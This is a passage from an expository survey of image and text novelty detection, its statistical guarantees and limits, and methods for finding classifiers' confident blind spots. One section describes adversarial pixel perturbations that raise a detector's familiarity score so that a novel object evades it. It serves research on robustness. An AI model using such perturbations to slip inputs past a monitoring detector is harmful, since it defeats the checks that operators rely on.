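The algorithm needed far less data than the theorem requires. With α = 0.1 and 10,000 items per sample, 95 of the 100 runs detected at least about 92% of the novel items. Guaranteeing that result under the theorem would require about 862,000 items per sample. The theorem has to cover every possible distribution of scores, and these novel items were fairly easy to detect. At the ideal threshold, only 1.4% of known-class items would have raised an alarm, and the algorithm averaged 2.7%. But the guarantee doesn't apply to the smaller sample, so a user who relies on it is trusting experience with similar data.

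The team also used six public datasets from the University of California, Irvine (UCI), treating some classes in each as known and the others as novel. In the 2018 paper, false alarm rates ranged from 3.6% to 26.9%, depending on the dataset and α. Detection rates were very close to 95% on the three largest datasets.

The 2022 paper repeated these experiments with different sample sizes, and false alarm rates ranged from 0.06% to 85.05%. The isolation forest separated the classes almost perfectly on the Shuttle dataset, but on Covertype it had to flag about 85% of items from known classes to catch 95% of the novel ones. On two image datasets, false alarm rates were about a third for handwritten digits and about two-thirds for photographs of objects.

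The theorem holds no matter how poor the detector is, because the algorithm can always lower the threshold until it flags nearly everything. On Covertype, staff would have to inspect nearly the whole sample. So a guaranteed miss rate is useful only if the false alarm rate is also acceptable, which depends on how well the detector separates known cases from novel ones.

### When nobody knows how many items are novel

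The formula needs a value for α. In the worked example, where F₀ = 0.50 and F_m = 0.455, assuming α = 0.11 instead of 0.10 raises the estimated miss rate from 5% to 9%. The algorithm would then lower the threshold, which increases false alarms but keeps misses within the target. Assuming α = 0.09 reduces the estimate to zero, so the algorithm would raise the threshold and miss more novel items than intended.

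Liu and colleagues proved that their guarantee still holds if the user enters an upper limit on α instead of its exact value, provided that novel items tend to score higher than known ones, as they do with any reasonable detector. But even a slight overestimate can cause many more false alarms. When the researchers overestimated α by 0.2 to 1 percentage points, the detection rate rose by 1 to 5 points and the false alarm rate by 1 to 33.6 points. In the later experiments on Shuttle, entering 0.108 when α was 0.1 raised false alarms from 0.2% to 17.4%.

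The two samples can rule out values of α that are too low, but not values that are too high. In the worked example, α = 0.08 would give a miss rate of about −6%, which is impossible. Values of 0.11, 0.2 or even 1 produce no such contradiction, because some novel items might have the same scores as known ones. The scores can therefore reveal only the smallest share of novel items that fits both samples. That share leaves out any unlisted mayfly that gets the same score as a listed one. The 2022 paper cites a proof by Blanchard, Lee and Scott that, without further assumptions about the data, no method can give a useful upper limit on the share of novel items.

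Liu and colleagues compared nine methods of estimating α. Several train a classifier to tell the clean sample from the mixture and infer α from how well it does. One of these adds some known-class items to the mixture as "spies" and uses their classifier scores to judge which other items are probably novel. The team's own method raises α until chance could explain any remaining difference between the estimated curve for F_a and a valid one.

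Most of the estimates improved with larger samples. On the real datasets, the spy method consistently overestimated α, which caused many false alarms. On artificial data, two of the classifier methods tended to underestimate it. The paper recommends one of these, C-ROC, when its three preferred estimates disagree. This may give good results on average, but the guarantee requires an upper limit on α, and an estimate that tends to be low can't serve as one. A laboratory that needs the guarantee would do better to have a biologist sort a random part of the mixture and use the result to set a cautious upper limit.

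### New kinds of novelty

The theorem assumes that the novel items a system meets in use come from the same distribution as those in the mixture. Suppose the detector misses 2% of twigs and 60% of specimens of an unlisted stonefly. If the novel items at one stream are 95% twigs and 5% these stoneflies, the overall miss rate is 4.9%, which meets a 5% target. At another stream, where they are half twigs and half stoneflies, the detector would miss 31% with the same threshold. Even at the first stream, where it meets the target, it misses most of the stoneflies.

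The theorem covers only kinds of novelty that were already in the unlabeled mixture when the threshold was set. It does not cover a kind that first appears later, which is closer to what Dietterich meant by an unknown unknown. A laboratory can reduce this problem by regularly collecting new mixtures and recalculating the threshold, but the threshold will always be based on the previous batch.

The known-class items must also come from the same distribution in both samples. Suppose a new lamp in the field makes known insects look slightly stranger, so that 49% of them score below the threshold instead of 50%. In the worked example, F_m would fall to 0.446 and the estimated miss rate to −4%, although the true rate would still be 5%. The algorithm would then raise the threshold and miss more novel items, because the formula attributes every difference between the samples to novel items.

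Liu and colleagues say that such a guarantee makes no sense against an adversary, because an adversary need not keep to a fixed distribution. They also acknowledge that rare dangers pose a difficulty. A user may be able to accept a lower detection rate if novel items are uncommon and mostly harmless, but if a single miss could be disastrous, the user must either collect more data or tolerate more false alarms.

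### How common are unseen classes?

A related statistical problem is to estimate how often something new will turn up. The Good–Turing estimator divides the number of classes that appear exactly once in a sample by the sample size. If a biologist identifies 1,000 randomly collected specimens and 12 species appear only once, the estimated chance that the next specimen belongs to an unseen species is 12/1,000, or 1.2%.

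This works because if we set aside each specimen in turn, we would find its species missing from the other 999 in exactly 12 cases. If the next specimen comes from the same source, the chance that its species is new should also be about 12 in 1,000.

The estimator requires a random sample, but the team deliberately collected many photographs of each of the 54 groups in the insect classifier's training set. No group appears only once, so the estimate would be zero, even though the nets contain many things outside those groups. The estimator also gives only a rate, so it can't identify which of the next 1,000 specimens are new.

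In *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification*, Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025) connect this idea to decisions about individual items. They start from conformal prediction, in which a classifier returns a set of labels instead of one. For a blurred photograph, the set might contain three kinds of stonefly. In the standard closed-world version, the user chooses a share, such as 90%, and the set contains the correct label at least that often.

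The guarantee for standard prediction sets fails when the correct label is not on the list of known labels. Xie and colleagues illustrate this with a model in which the chance of a new label after n observations is θ/(θ + n), where θ controls how often new labels appear. With θ = 100 and n = 100, the next item has a 50% chance of having a new label. Standard sets can't contain new labels, so they include the correct label at most 50% of the time instead of the intended 90%.

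The paper's remedy is to let the set include a "joker", a symbol that stands for every unseen class. For each item, the system uses conformal Good–Turing p-values to test the hypothesis that the label is new, and adds the joker if it can't rule this out. The method divides the permitted 10% error rate between this test and the choice of ordinary labels. On simulated and real data, the resulting sets contained the correct answer as often as intended, counting the joker as correct for a new class.

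Bates and colleagues test whether an item comes from a different distribution than the known items. Xie and colleagues instead assume that a single source produces all the items and that some of its classes have not appeared yet, as with rare species in a stream. Their method would therefore cover a species that turns up for the first time, provided that the source has not changed.

It still doesn't guarantee the share of novelties that the system detects. The test limits the probability, across all items, that an item is new but the test rules that out. If only 1.2% of items are new, a test that missed all of them would make this error on 1.2% of items, well within a 5% limit. The joker is most informative when new classes are common.

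### Limits on any detector

In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, which extends a 2022 conference paper, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) asked whether a detector can learn to recognise novelties from known-class data alone. They call the problem learnable if some algorithm, given enough training data, can perform as close as one likes to the best available classifier. The same algorithm must do this for every combination of known and novel distributions under consideration, and a single rate of improvement must hold for all of them.

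The share of missed novelties can't be guaranteed if known and novel items can overlap, meaning that some of them look the same. If an unlisted mayfly is indistinguishable from a listed one, flagging both causes false alarms, and accepting both causes misses. The better choice depends on which mayfly is more common, but the algorithm can't learn this from training data that contain only the listed one. Whichever choice it makes will be wrong at some streams.

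Learning can be impossible even when known and novel items never overlap. Fang and colleagues proved that, for a standard type of neural network, the problem in this case is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital photographs of a fixed size meet this condition, since each pixel can take only a limited number of values. But there are so many possible photographs that the result offers little practical reassurance.

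More encouragingly, the researchers also found conditions under which detection is learnable when there are only finitely many possible distributions of known-class data. They concluded that it is learnable for images when the novel ones clearly differ from the known ones in both subject and style. This agrees with experiments in which detectors did better on classes very different from the known ones than on similar classes. Overall, they concluded that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere, and that different settings need different detectors.

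*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) relaxes the definition of learnability by letting the amount of data needed depend on the distributions. Several of the impossible cases then become possible, and the paper gives algorithms for them. Others remain impossible, including some in which known and novel items do not overlap. The weaker definition is less useful to someone deploying a system, because without knowing what the novel items are like, they can't tell whether they have collected enough data.

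These results are consistent with the guarantee Liu and colleagues proved. Fang and colleagues consider an algorithm that is trained only on known-class items and must do nearly as well as possible on known and novel items together. Liu and colleagues' algorithm also receives an unlabeled sample containing novel items and an upper limit on the share that are novel, and it has to control only the share of novel items it misses. With the identical mayflies, it could meet a strict target only by flagging both species.

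## Why do deep novelty detectors work, and when do they fail?

In a table of measurements, a new class often stands out. A well-known dataset lists the petal and sepal lengths of three species of iris. If a program is trained only on *versicolor* and *virginica*, any *setosa* flower is an obvious outlier, because its petals are much shorter.

A deep network turns each image into hundreds or thousands of numbers, called features, and its last layer combines these into logits. An obvious way to detect novel images is to look for outliers among the features. The Mahalanobis method, for example, computes the average features of each known class and measures how far a new image is from the nearest average, allowing for how much the features normally vary and which of them vary together.

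In 2022, Thomas Dietterich and Alex Guyer tried to explain why methods like this had brought so little benefit. Vaze and colleagues had shown that the maximum logit of a well-trained classifier could match them. But logits are trained to tell the known classes apart, so it is not obvious why they should reveal a class that was missing from training.

### The familiarity hypothesis

Dietterich and Guyer proposed that the maximum logit works mainly by registering the absence of familiar features, not the presence of new ones. They called this the familiarity hypothesis. A class's logit is a weighted sum of the features:

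ℓₖ = Σⱼ wⱼₖ zⱼ

Here zⱼ is the activation of feature j, meaning how strongly it responds to the image, and wⱼₖ is its weight for class k. The simplest case is a "positive presence feature", which responds when some pattern is present and raises the logit of a class. The following invented example shows three of them for one group of stoneflies:

| Feature | Weight | Activation for a stonefly | Activation for a twig |
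|---|---|---|---|
| Two tails | 1.0 | 3 | 0 |
| Wing pads | 0.5 | 4 | 1 |
| Jointed legs | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Logit | | 6 | 1 |

The twig's bark adds nothing to the sum, because the network could learn to tell insects apart without a feature for bark. If the twig activates the features of the other 53 groups just as weakly, its maximum logit will be about 1, and a detector with a threshold of 3 will flag it.

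Earlier research had found that novel images produce smaller activations overall. Dietterich and Guyer studied this in more detail in a network trained on six of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. On average, about ten features had an activation above 1 for images from the known classes, compared with six for images from the other four. When they plotted the features, the known classes formed six separate clusters and the novel images mostly fell in the middle.

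These findings show that novel images activate fewer features, but some of the missing activations could be responses to the background. To check, the researchers trained a classifier on eight kinds of object, including dogs, boats and trains, and held back seven others, including cats, buses and sofas. They then blurred the object in each photograph and left the background sharp. If a feature's activation changed, that feature must have depended at least partly on the object.

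Blurring lowered the activation of some features, which the researchers called presence features, and raised that of others, which they called absence features. Either type can have a positive or negative weight. For the novel image with the lowest maximum logit, they calculated how much each type had contributed to the drop below the predicted class's usual logit:

| Type of feature | Contribution to the drop |
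|---|---|
| Positive presence | 6.23 |
| Negative absence | 1.11 |
| Negative presence | 0.13 |
| Positive absence | 0.05 |

Positive presence features account for 83% of the total. A large share for negative presence features would have counted against the hypothesis, because it would have meant that the logit fell in response to evidence against the class in the image. Across all 857 novel images, positive presence features explained nearly all the variation in the score.

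The researchers sorted the features using only known-class images, so a feature that responds only to novel objects would count as neutral and drop out of these sums. But they report reaching the same conclusions when they removed the cut-off for neutral features.

### Three predictions

Dietterich and Guyer first predicted that the maximum logit would beat the Mahalanobis method, because it uses only the features that matter for each class. The AUROCs bore this out:

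| Test | Maximum logit | Maximum softmax probability | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (6 known classes, 4 novel) | 88.3% | 87.8% | 59.7% |
| CIFAR-100 (10 known, 10 novel) | 75.7% | 72.6% | 54.0% |
| ImageNette (6 known, 4 novel) | 81.4% | 78.4% | 45.4% |
| ImageNet, easier novel classes | 81.8% | 78.5% | 63.5% |
| ImageNet, harder novel classes | 73.2% | 71.8% | 51.5% |

The Mahalanobis method's defeat only weakly supports the hypothesis, though a win would have counted against it, because irrelevant features could drown out the useful ones whether those registered absence or presence. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, found direct evidence that irrelevant features have this effect. They kept only the main directions in which the features of known and novel images varied, using whichever number of directions worked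 best. This raised the Mahalanobis method's AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the directions that helped with one set of novel images made detection worse on others, so choosing them would require knowing in advance what the novel images would be.

The second prediction was that hiding a familiar object would make the image look novel. When the researchers blurred the main object in known-class images, the AUROC for separating them from novel images fell from 67.1% to 54.0%, close to chance. This drop is consistent with the score depending on the object's familiar features. Blurring a whole object is an extreme test, though, and the AUROC would presumably fall less if the object were only partly hidden, like an insect half covered by a leaf.

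The third was that training on extra classes would help by producing more informative features. The CIFAR-100 experiment used ten known classes, ten novel classes, and the remaining 80 as extra training classes. The score was still the maximum over only the ten known logits. The average AUROC over five random splits rose from 75.7% to 88.6%.

A lack of improvement would have counted against the hypothesis, but the improvement doesn't confirm it, because a network trained on 90 classes might also have gained features that respond to new objects. The activations are more informative than the improvement, since novel images still activated fewer features than known ones did. Even with the extra training, the Mahalanobis method reached only 58.8%.

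### The familiarity trap

If the score measures familiarity, a novel object that shares most of its parts with a known class should escape detection. Lang, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024) call this the "familiarity trap" in *From Coarse to Fine-Grained Open-Set Recognition*. They studied it with photographs from iNaturalist, a site where the public records wildlife. They trained one network on 745 bird species and another on 1,501 insect species, both from scratch, because a network already trained on other photographs might have seen some of the "novel" species.

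One study grouped novel species by their distance from the nearest known species in the biological classification. The closest shared a genus with a known species, and the most distant were plants and fungi. Detection generally improved with distance. For novel species in a known genus, the maximum logit had an AUROC of 68.0% for birds and 75.3% for insects.

Li and colleagues produced an extreme case by training a small network on aircraft, cats and trucks. It identified these classes with 95% accuracy, but the task did not require features that distinguish cats from dogs. When they gave it photographs of dogs, the dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with those of cats, and the Mahalanobis method's AUROC was 53.7%.

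Lang and colleagues tried to make the network rely less on features that related species share. They trained it to name a bird's species while penalising features that reveal its genus, family or order. For novel birds in a known genus, the AUROC rose from 68.0% to 69.9%, but detection of more distant species got worse.

This gain probably did not come from removing shared features. Training a network to do the opposite, by predicting genus, family and order as well, still raised the AUROC, to 69.3%. For insects, both strategies gave 76.6%. The penalty had a clearer advantage in the area under the precision–recall curve, scoring 69.1% for birds compared with 65.9% for the opposite strategy.

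More detailed labels helped more consistently. Networks trained to name species detected even new families and orders better than networks trained only on those broader groups. This fits Dietterich and Guyer's third prediction, because finer distinctions require more specific features.

### Familiar surroundings

A photograph may show a listed stonefly next to an unlisted worm. The stonefly activates its usual features, so the maximum logit should stay high and the detector should miss the worm. Dietterich and Guyer predicted this failure but did not test it, and they had removed photographs with several objects from the blurring experiment. They suggested locating the objects first and scoring each one separately. This would help only if the program that locates objects also finds the worm.

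Some indirect evidence suggests that familiar surroundings matter. In the iNaturalist tests, plants and fungi were the most distant from the known species, yet harder to detect than animals from other branches of the classification. Lang and colleagues suggest that the training images often showed plants behind the birds and insects, which made plants familiar to the networks.

Several known objects in one photograph can cause the opposite error, making a known image look novel. Li and colleagues found that having more than one correct label made classifiers less certain about an ImageNet photograph. Scores based on logits could barely distinguish such photographs from novel images, with an AUROC of about 60%.

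### Attacks on the score

Dietterich and Guyer also predicted that an attacker could easily raise at least one logit and hide a novel object. Enevoldsen, Gundersen and colleagues (2023), in *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks*, tested this on a network that knew 20 classes of small photographs, with 180 other classes as novelties. The simplest attack makes each pixel lighter or darker, whichever would raise the familiarity score, and changes every pixel by the same small amount. A stronger version repeats this in smaller steps. Shifting each pixel the other way lowers the score and makes a known object look novel.

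Without an attack, the AUROC was 83%. When the attacker knew which images were novel and raised only their familiarity scores, one step cut the AUROC to 12% and repeated steps cut it to 1%. At 1%, nearly every novel image scored as more familiar than nearly every known one. Lowering only the scores of known images cut the AUROC to 34% with one step and 6% with repeated steps.

The results changed when the attacker did not know which images were novel and applied the same attack to every image. Raising all the scores largely preserved the ranking, because the scores of known images rose along with those of novel ones. Lowering them disrupted the ranking more, because the scores of known images tended to fall further.

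Enevoldsen and colleagues conclude that easily raised logits are a serious weakness only against an informed attacker. But this distinction offers limited protection, because someone who wants to slip a particular novel object past a detector already knows that it is novel. An operator would also normally set the threshold before any attack. In these tests, the attack raised the typical novel image's score above 99% of the original scores, so the image would pass any reasonable threshold even if known images' scores had risen further. Both kinds of attacker had full access to the network, and the experiments covered only one network and one dataset.

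### Can a network detect what is new?

Dietterich and Guyer thought that reliance on familiarity was probably unavoidable when features are learned from data without the novel classes. They compared it to an experiment, published in 1970, in which Colin Blakemore and Grahame Cooper raised kittens among only vertical or only horizontal stripes. The cats were later almost blind to lines in the direction they had not seen. When someone shook an upright rod, the cat raised with vertical stripes played with it, while the cat raised with horizontal stripes ignored it.

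A network trained on a wider range of images may well have a feature for bark. But the last layer of an insect classifier doesn't need that feature to tell insects apart, so the maximum logit could still miss information in the features. To get around this, Dietterich and Guyer suggested learning what interesting image content looks like in general. A region that looked interesting but activated few of the expected features might contain a new object.

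Sivaprasad and Fritz (2023), in *Don't Miss Out on Novelty*, tried a related idea, which was to measure how much of an image the network leaves unexplained. They used a B-cos network, a design whose entire calculation for a given image reduces to a single set of weights, one for each input value. These weights form a pattern that can be compared with the image itself. If θ is the angle between the two, the novelty score is

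1 − cos θ

A perfect match scores 0, and a pattern at right angles to the image scores 1. To detect new kinds of object rather than surface flaws, the researchers made the same comparison using features from a later layer instead of the pixels. They added the result to a familiarity score, the distance to the two most similar training images.

Each test had a single normal class. The second score helped a lot in some tests but not in all. With dogs as the normal class and wolves as the novelty, accuracy rose from 78% to 91%. It rose from 87% to 96% for birds against kangaroos, but stayed at 90% for cats against rabbits. The combined method's AUROC averages 94.6% over eight benchmarks, compared with 93.9% for the best rival. (The paper gives its average as 95.3%, which does not match its individual results.) On photographs of factory defects, the combined method reached 89.3%, well behind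 a specialised method's 99.1%.

Sivaprasad and Fritz report cutting errors by up to 40%, but they call these errors misses in some places and false alarms in others. They also chose each threshold using the right answers, which a deployed system would not have. Their method goes beyond counting missing features by looking at the content left unexplained. But that content could be an odd shadow or an unusual background, so it does not always mean a new class.

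### The wrong question

More broadly, Li and colleagues consider classifiers trained only on known classes "fundamentally flawed" as a way of detecting new ones, however good the scoring formula. Their reason is that neither feature distances nor logits measure the probability that an image comes from a different distribution. Feature distances show whether the image's features are unusual, and logits show whether the choice among known labels is uncertain.

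To find out how much of the error a better formula could remove, Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the features of both known images and novel ones, which a real detector would not have for training. On difficult tests, even this "oracle" could not fully separate the two groups. With the largest network, which had learned from images across the internet, its AUROC was still more than 5 percentage points short of perfect. Li and colleagues call this error irreducible, but it is strictly a limit for linear classifiers. A more flexible oracle might separate the groups better using the same features.

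Larger networks and broader training improved detection, but slowly. In a comparison of 14 networks, detectors based on logits missed more than 60% of novel images on average at a false alarm rate of 5%.

Other remedies had problems of their own:

- **Uncertainty about the model.** Some methods measure how much doubt remains about the network's settings, given limited training data. This doubt shrinks as the data grow, but novel objects do not become rarer. In a test with aircraft, dogs and trucks, detection got worse as the researchers added training images.
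- **An extra class for everything else.** A network learned keyboards and porcupines as known classes, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It then recognised bottles and cans as "other", but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.
- **Training for doubt.** Teaching a network to be unsure about a varied set of outside images improved most novelty tests. But it cut accuracy by over 10% on known classes under changed conditions.

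Modelling the known data directly doesn't solve the problem either. In an example from Li and colleagues, each item has a single measurement, which varies around 0 for known items and around 2 for novel ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. A perfect model of the known items treats −2 and 2 as equally unusual, although an item at 2 is far more likely to be novel. Using distance from 0 as the anomaly score gives an AUROC of about 86%. Using the measurement itself as the score gives 92%, the best possible, but a designer would need some knowledge of where novel items lie to choose it.

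In general, the best novelty score for an item x is p(x | novel) ÷ p(x | known), its likelihood under the distribution of novel items divided by its likelihood under the distribution of known items. We can estimate only the denominator from known data. The unlabeled mixture that Liu and colleagues used adds some information about the numerator, for the kinds of novelty it contains.

This supports the claim that classifier-based detectors measure the wrong quantity, but it doesn't show that they are useless. Low familiarity and novelty often go together, as they do for a twig among insects. Li and colleagues themselves recommend training on many classes when someone has to use a classifier to detect novelty. They also want researchers to decide first whether a system should flag a change or cope with it.

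Faulty tests can make detectors look worse than they are. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes a benchmark whose supposedly novel images included a class from the network's training data. Correcting this raised the AUROC from 32.6% to 91.1%. The paper presents its finding as complementing, not rebutting, the argument of Li and colleagues. On a different set of tests, it also found a gap between detectors without examples of novelty and an oracle that has them.

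## How are a model's confident mistakes found?

A novelty detector can catch only inputs that differ from the training data, but a model can also be wrong about an input that resembles that data. For example, the classifier that learned to tell dogs from cats by colour may call a white dog a cat with as much confidence as it has in its correct answers. Only someone who knows the right answer can spot the mistake. Nobody can check every answer, so the practical problem is deciding which ones to check.

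### Why the usual tests miss blind spots

The obvious approach is to check a random sample. Attenberg and colleagues estimated the effort this would take for a model that detects hate speech. Suppose that 1 web page in 1,000 contains hate speech, and that the model misjudges 5% of hateful pages and 5% of harmless ones. A random sample of 20,000 pages would contain about 20 hateful pages, and the model would pass one of them as harmless. To find that page, people would have to read through the sample, which would also include about 1,000 harmless pages that the model had flagged. An unusual kind of hate speech would be much harder to find.

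Some errors are found without any checking. If a bank's model misses a fraudulent card payment, the customer will usually complain. But a firm that places an advertisement next to a hateful page may never find out.

Active learning is a common way to reduce the number of labels people have to supply. The program chooses which items they label, and most versions choose the items the model is least certain about. This often improves a model efficiently, but it directs people away from blind spots. If a classifier labels a white dog "cat" with 0.98 confidence and a blurred black animal "cat" with 0.55 confidence, the program will choose the blurred animal for labeling.

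A third option is to divide the confidence scale into equal bands and check the same number of items from each. Attenberg and colleagues describe this as standard practice. This method finds more errors than a simple random sample because it includes more low-confidence answers, but the model was already unsure about most of those errors.

### Paying people to beat the model

Attenberg and colleagues presented their alternative, Beat the Machine, in 2011 and published a journal version in 2015. They compared it to a firm hiring "white hat" hackers to break into its computers. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, submitted the addresses of web pages they expected the model to misjudge. Trusted judges then decided what each page contained.

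In the first version, workers earned 1 cent for every five addresses and up to 50 cents for each page that the model got wrong. They had to wait minutes or hours for the judges, so they could not tell how well they were doing. The researchers therefore had the model classify each page immediately. But workers then found it easiest to submit harmless pages that the model had flagged, which were plentiful and of little interest. Some cheated by submitting random pages and insisting that the model was wrong.

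To fix this, the researchers created separate tasks for offensive pages the model classified as harmless and for harmless pages it flagged. They also made the payment proportional to the model's confidence in its wrong answer. Workers earned the full 50 cents for an error with nearly 100% confidence and less for one with 75% confidence. They received a small bonus for pages the model classified correctly but with low confidence, such as a hateful page it rated only 60% likely to be hateful.

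The researchers tested the method on two models and compared it with sampling from equal confidence bands:

| Model | Errors among sampled pages | Errors among workers' submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Adult content | 16% | more than 25% |
| Hate speech | 9% | 27% |

In a quarter of the errors that workers found, the model was 100% confident that an offensive page was harmless. In most of the errors found by sampling, the model was only narrowly wrong.

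The percentages do not directly compare effort. Workers saw the model's classification before submitting a page, so they could discard pages it had classified correctly, and the figures do not include how many pages they looked at first. However, sampling from equal bands was a demanding baseline, because a simple random sample would have contained far fewer errors.

Attenberg and colleagues also checked whether the workers had merely collected oddities. They trained a new classifier on the errors the workers had found, to separate offensive pages from harmless ones. It did well on errors held back from its training, which suggests that the errors followed patterns. However, it did poorly on the pages from sampling, and a classifier trained on those pages did poorly on the errors the workers had found. The two methods had evidently covered different parts of the web.

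People can also propose cases that no existing dataset contains. Panos Ipeirotis, one of the method's inventors, told the NYU Center for Data Science about a system for detecting misconduct at financial institutions. Its data covered past misconduct, so his team asked financial analysts to think of kinds that nobody had caught yet. Google used a similar idea in a public contest that ran until April 2021, inviting researchers and developers to find examples that models confidently misclassified.

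### Letting an algorithm choose what to check

Beat the Machine leaves the whole search to people. In Lakkaraju and colleagues' method, an algorithm chooses each item and a person supplies the correct label. The algorithm needs only the model's answers and confidence scores, so someone could use it to examine a commercial product without seeing its code or training data.

The user first picks a class for which wrong answers are costly, such as "cat", and a confidence threshold, which was 0.65 in the experiments. The algorithm then searches the items that the model has put in that class with confidence above the threshold. It relies on two assumptions:

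- Confident mistakes cluster. If one white dog fools the model, others probably will too.
- The features available to the search can distinguish the cluster, even if the model ignored them.

If either assumption fails, the mistakes already found don't help find the next one, and the search can do no better than choosing at random.

The first stage divides the items into groups, each described by a short combination of conditions on the items' features, such as "white fur and no whiskers" for animals. A description gets a lower penalty if its items have similar features and similar confidence scores, if they differ from the items in other groups, and if it has few conditions. The algorithm repeatedly picks the description that covers the most ungrouped items relative to its penalty, until every item belongs to a group.

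The second stage decides which group to query. This is a bandit problem, named after the slot machine or "one-armed bandit". A gambler facing several machines has to divide the available plays between the machine that has paid best so far and others that might pay better. Here each group is a machine, and each query earns a reward:

reward = (1 if the model was wrong, otherwise 0) − γ × cost of the query

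The user sets γ, which determines how much costs matter. Lakkaraju and colleagues used 0.2 and gave every image a cost of 1, so finding an error scored 0.8 and finding a correct answer scored −0.2. For text, longer passages had a higher cost because people take longer to read them.

The algorithm queries every group once. After that, it always queries the group with the highest score:

score = average reward + √(2 ln t ÷ n)

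In this simplified version, t is the number of queries so far and n is the number made in that group. The second term is a bonus for groups the algorithm has little information about.

Suppose that the model has confidently labeled 2,000 images as cats. The first stage puts them into two groups of 1,000, one mostly of white dogs and the other mostly of white cats. The first query in the dog group finds a dog and earns 0.8. The first query in the cat group finds a cat and loses 0.2. The next three rounds might go as follows:

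| Round | Score of the dog group | Score of the cat group | Group queried | Animal found | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 + 1.18 = 1.98 | −0.20 + 1.18 = 0.98 | Dogs | Cat | −0.2 |
| 2 | 0.30 + 1.05 = 1.35 | −0.20 + 1.48 = 1.28 | Dogs | Dog | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.47 + 0.96 = 1.43 | −0.20 + 1.67 = 1.47 | Cats | Cat | −0.2 |

The cat group's average never improves, but its bonus grows while the algorithm isn't querying it. In round 3 the bonus is large enough that the algorithm queries the group again. The query finds no error, so the cat group's score falls to 1.07 and the algorithm returns to the dog group.

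The full algorithm also accounts for each query removing an item from its group, which makes older results a less reliable guide to what is left. It weights each result by the number of items left now divided by the number left just after that result. In a group of ten, the first result has a weight of 4/9 after six queries. In groups of 1,000, the weights stay close to 1 for the first few queries, so the table leaves out the weighting.

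### What the guided search found

Lakkaraju and colleagues tested the method on four datasets:

- **Film reviews:** 10,000 snippets, which the model labeled as positive or negative.
- **Subjectivity:** 10,000 snippets, which it labeled as subjective or objective.
- **Amazon reviews:** 50,000 reviews of electronics and books. The model learned from the electronics reviews, and the researchers tested it on the books.
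- **Cats and dogs:** 25,000 photographs. All the dogs in the training set were black, and none of the cats were.

For the first two, the researchers created blind spots by removing some kinds of negative or subjective snippets from the training data. In each test, the algorithm could query 20% of the confident answers in the chosen class.

The first stage concentrated the errors in fewer groups, as intended. Its groups scored 32–37% lower than random groups of the same sizes on a measure of how evenly errors are spread. The researchers judged the second stage by comparing its total reward with that of an ideal search that always queries the most promising group. Their algorithm came closest to the ideal on three datasets, but an existing bandit algorithm did slightly better on the Amazon reviews.

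On the photographs, the complete method also did better than checking at random, checking the least confident answers, or checking the items least like the training data. The algorithm queried a group of white chihuahuas often until none were left. It also queried a group of brown dogs often, but it soon queried a group of white cats only rarely.

These results support the method only where its assumptions hold. In three of the four datasets, the researchers created the blind spots by removing whole kinds of item, which makes clustering likely. The Amazon test is more realistic because its errors came from applying a model to a different product. A threshold of 0.65 is also low for a "confident" answer, so some of the errors may have been made with only moderate confidence.

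*A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* combines this kind of search with the earlier contest. It learns simple rules that approximate how the model makes its confident predictions, then asks workers for counterexamples. If the rule were "white animals are cats", a worker could submit a photograph of a white dog. The rules help workers decide where to look, and workers can still supply examples missing from the test data.

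### Finding the same mistake again

Bansal and Weld objected that rewarding every error encourages the search to keep returning to a group where it has already found errors, although a tenth misclassified white chihuahua reveals little that the first nine did not. Counting errors also gives no credit for showing how far a blind spot extends, and it gives a rare case the same weight as one that users will meet every day.

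The researchers demonstrated the problem on photographs of cats and dogs, after removing only black cats from the training set. The first five errors found by the best bandit strategy looked very much alike, and most of the errors it found were striped tabby cats near a cage, apparently a blind spot that nobody had planned.

Bansal and Weld proposed to reward coverage instead. Each error that the search finds "explains" similar items, and the value of a set of errors S is

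U = Σₓ cₓ × max sim(x, s)

The sum runs over all the confident answers x in the chosen class, including those not yet checked. The model's confidence in x is cₓ, and sim(x, s) is the similarity between x and an error s, which ranges from nearly 0 to 1. For each x, only the most similar error in S counts.

In a simple example, a model labels three tabbies and three black cats as dogs, each with a confidence of 1. The similarity is 0.9 between two cats of the same kind and 0.1 between cats of different kinds. Finding one tabby is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 3 × 0.1 = 3.1. After that, a second tabby adds only 0.1 and a black cat adds 2.5, whereas a simple count of mistakes would give both the same credit.

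Finding the best possible set is intractable, even for someone who knows where all the errors are. But with that knowledge, a greedy search that always took the most valuable error next would be guaranteed to come within a constant factor of the best result, because an error never adds more to a set than it would have added to a smaller set within it.

A real search has to guess where the errors are. Bansal and Weld's algorithm multiplies the coverage that each item would add by the estimated probability that the item is an error, and queries the item with the highest product. The initial probability comes from the model's confidence. The algorithm then updates it for each cluster of similar items:

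new estimate = (λ × initial estimate + errors found) ÷ (λ + queries made)

With an initial estimate of 0.2 and λ = 5, three errors in four queries raise the estimate to 4/9, or 44%. The following results are for re-created versions of the four datasets:

| Dataset | Average gain in coverage over the bandit | Share of the all-knowing greedy search's coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Subjectivity | 24% | 63% |
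| Film reviews | 43% | 59% |
| Amazon reviews | 42% | 74% |
| Cats and dogs | 46% | 48% |

The bandit even did worse than checking the least confident answers. Bansal and Weld expected this, because its inventors had designed it to find as many errors as possible rather than to cover the range of errors. The comparison shows that these two aims lead to different searches. The first suits a firm that wants to correct as many wrong records as possible, while the second suits someone deciding whether to buy a model, who needs to know the range of its failures.

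Another weakness of the coverage measure is that it gives credit for every item similar to an error, even if the model is right about that item. If the model mislabels one white dog as a cat, finding that error could earn credit for many white cats that the model labeled correctly. Bansal and Weld measured similarity between photographs by comparing pixels, which makes this more likely because a dog and a cat in the same pose against the same wall may have similar pixels. They also noted that finding a correct answer earns no credit in their model, although it could help mark the edge of a blind spot.

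### Finding patterns in known errors

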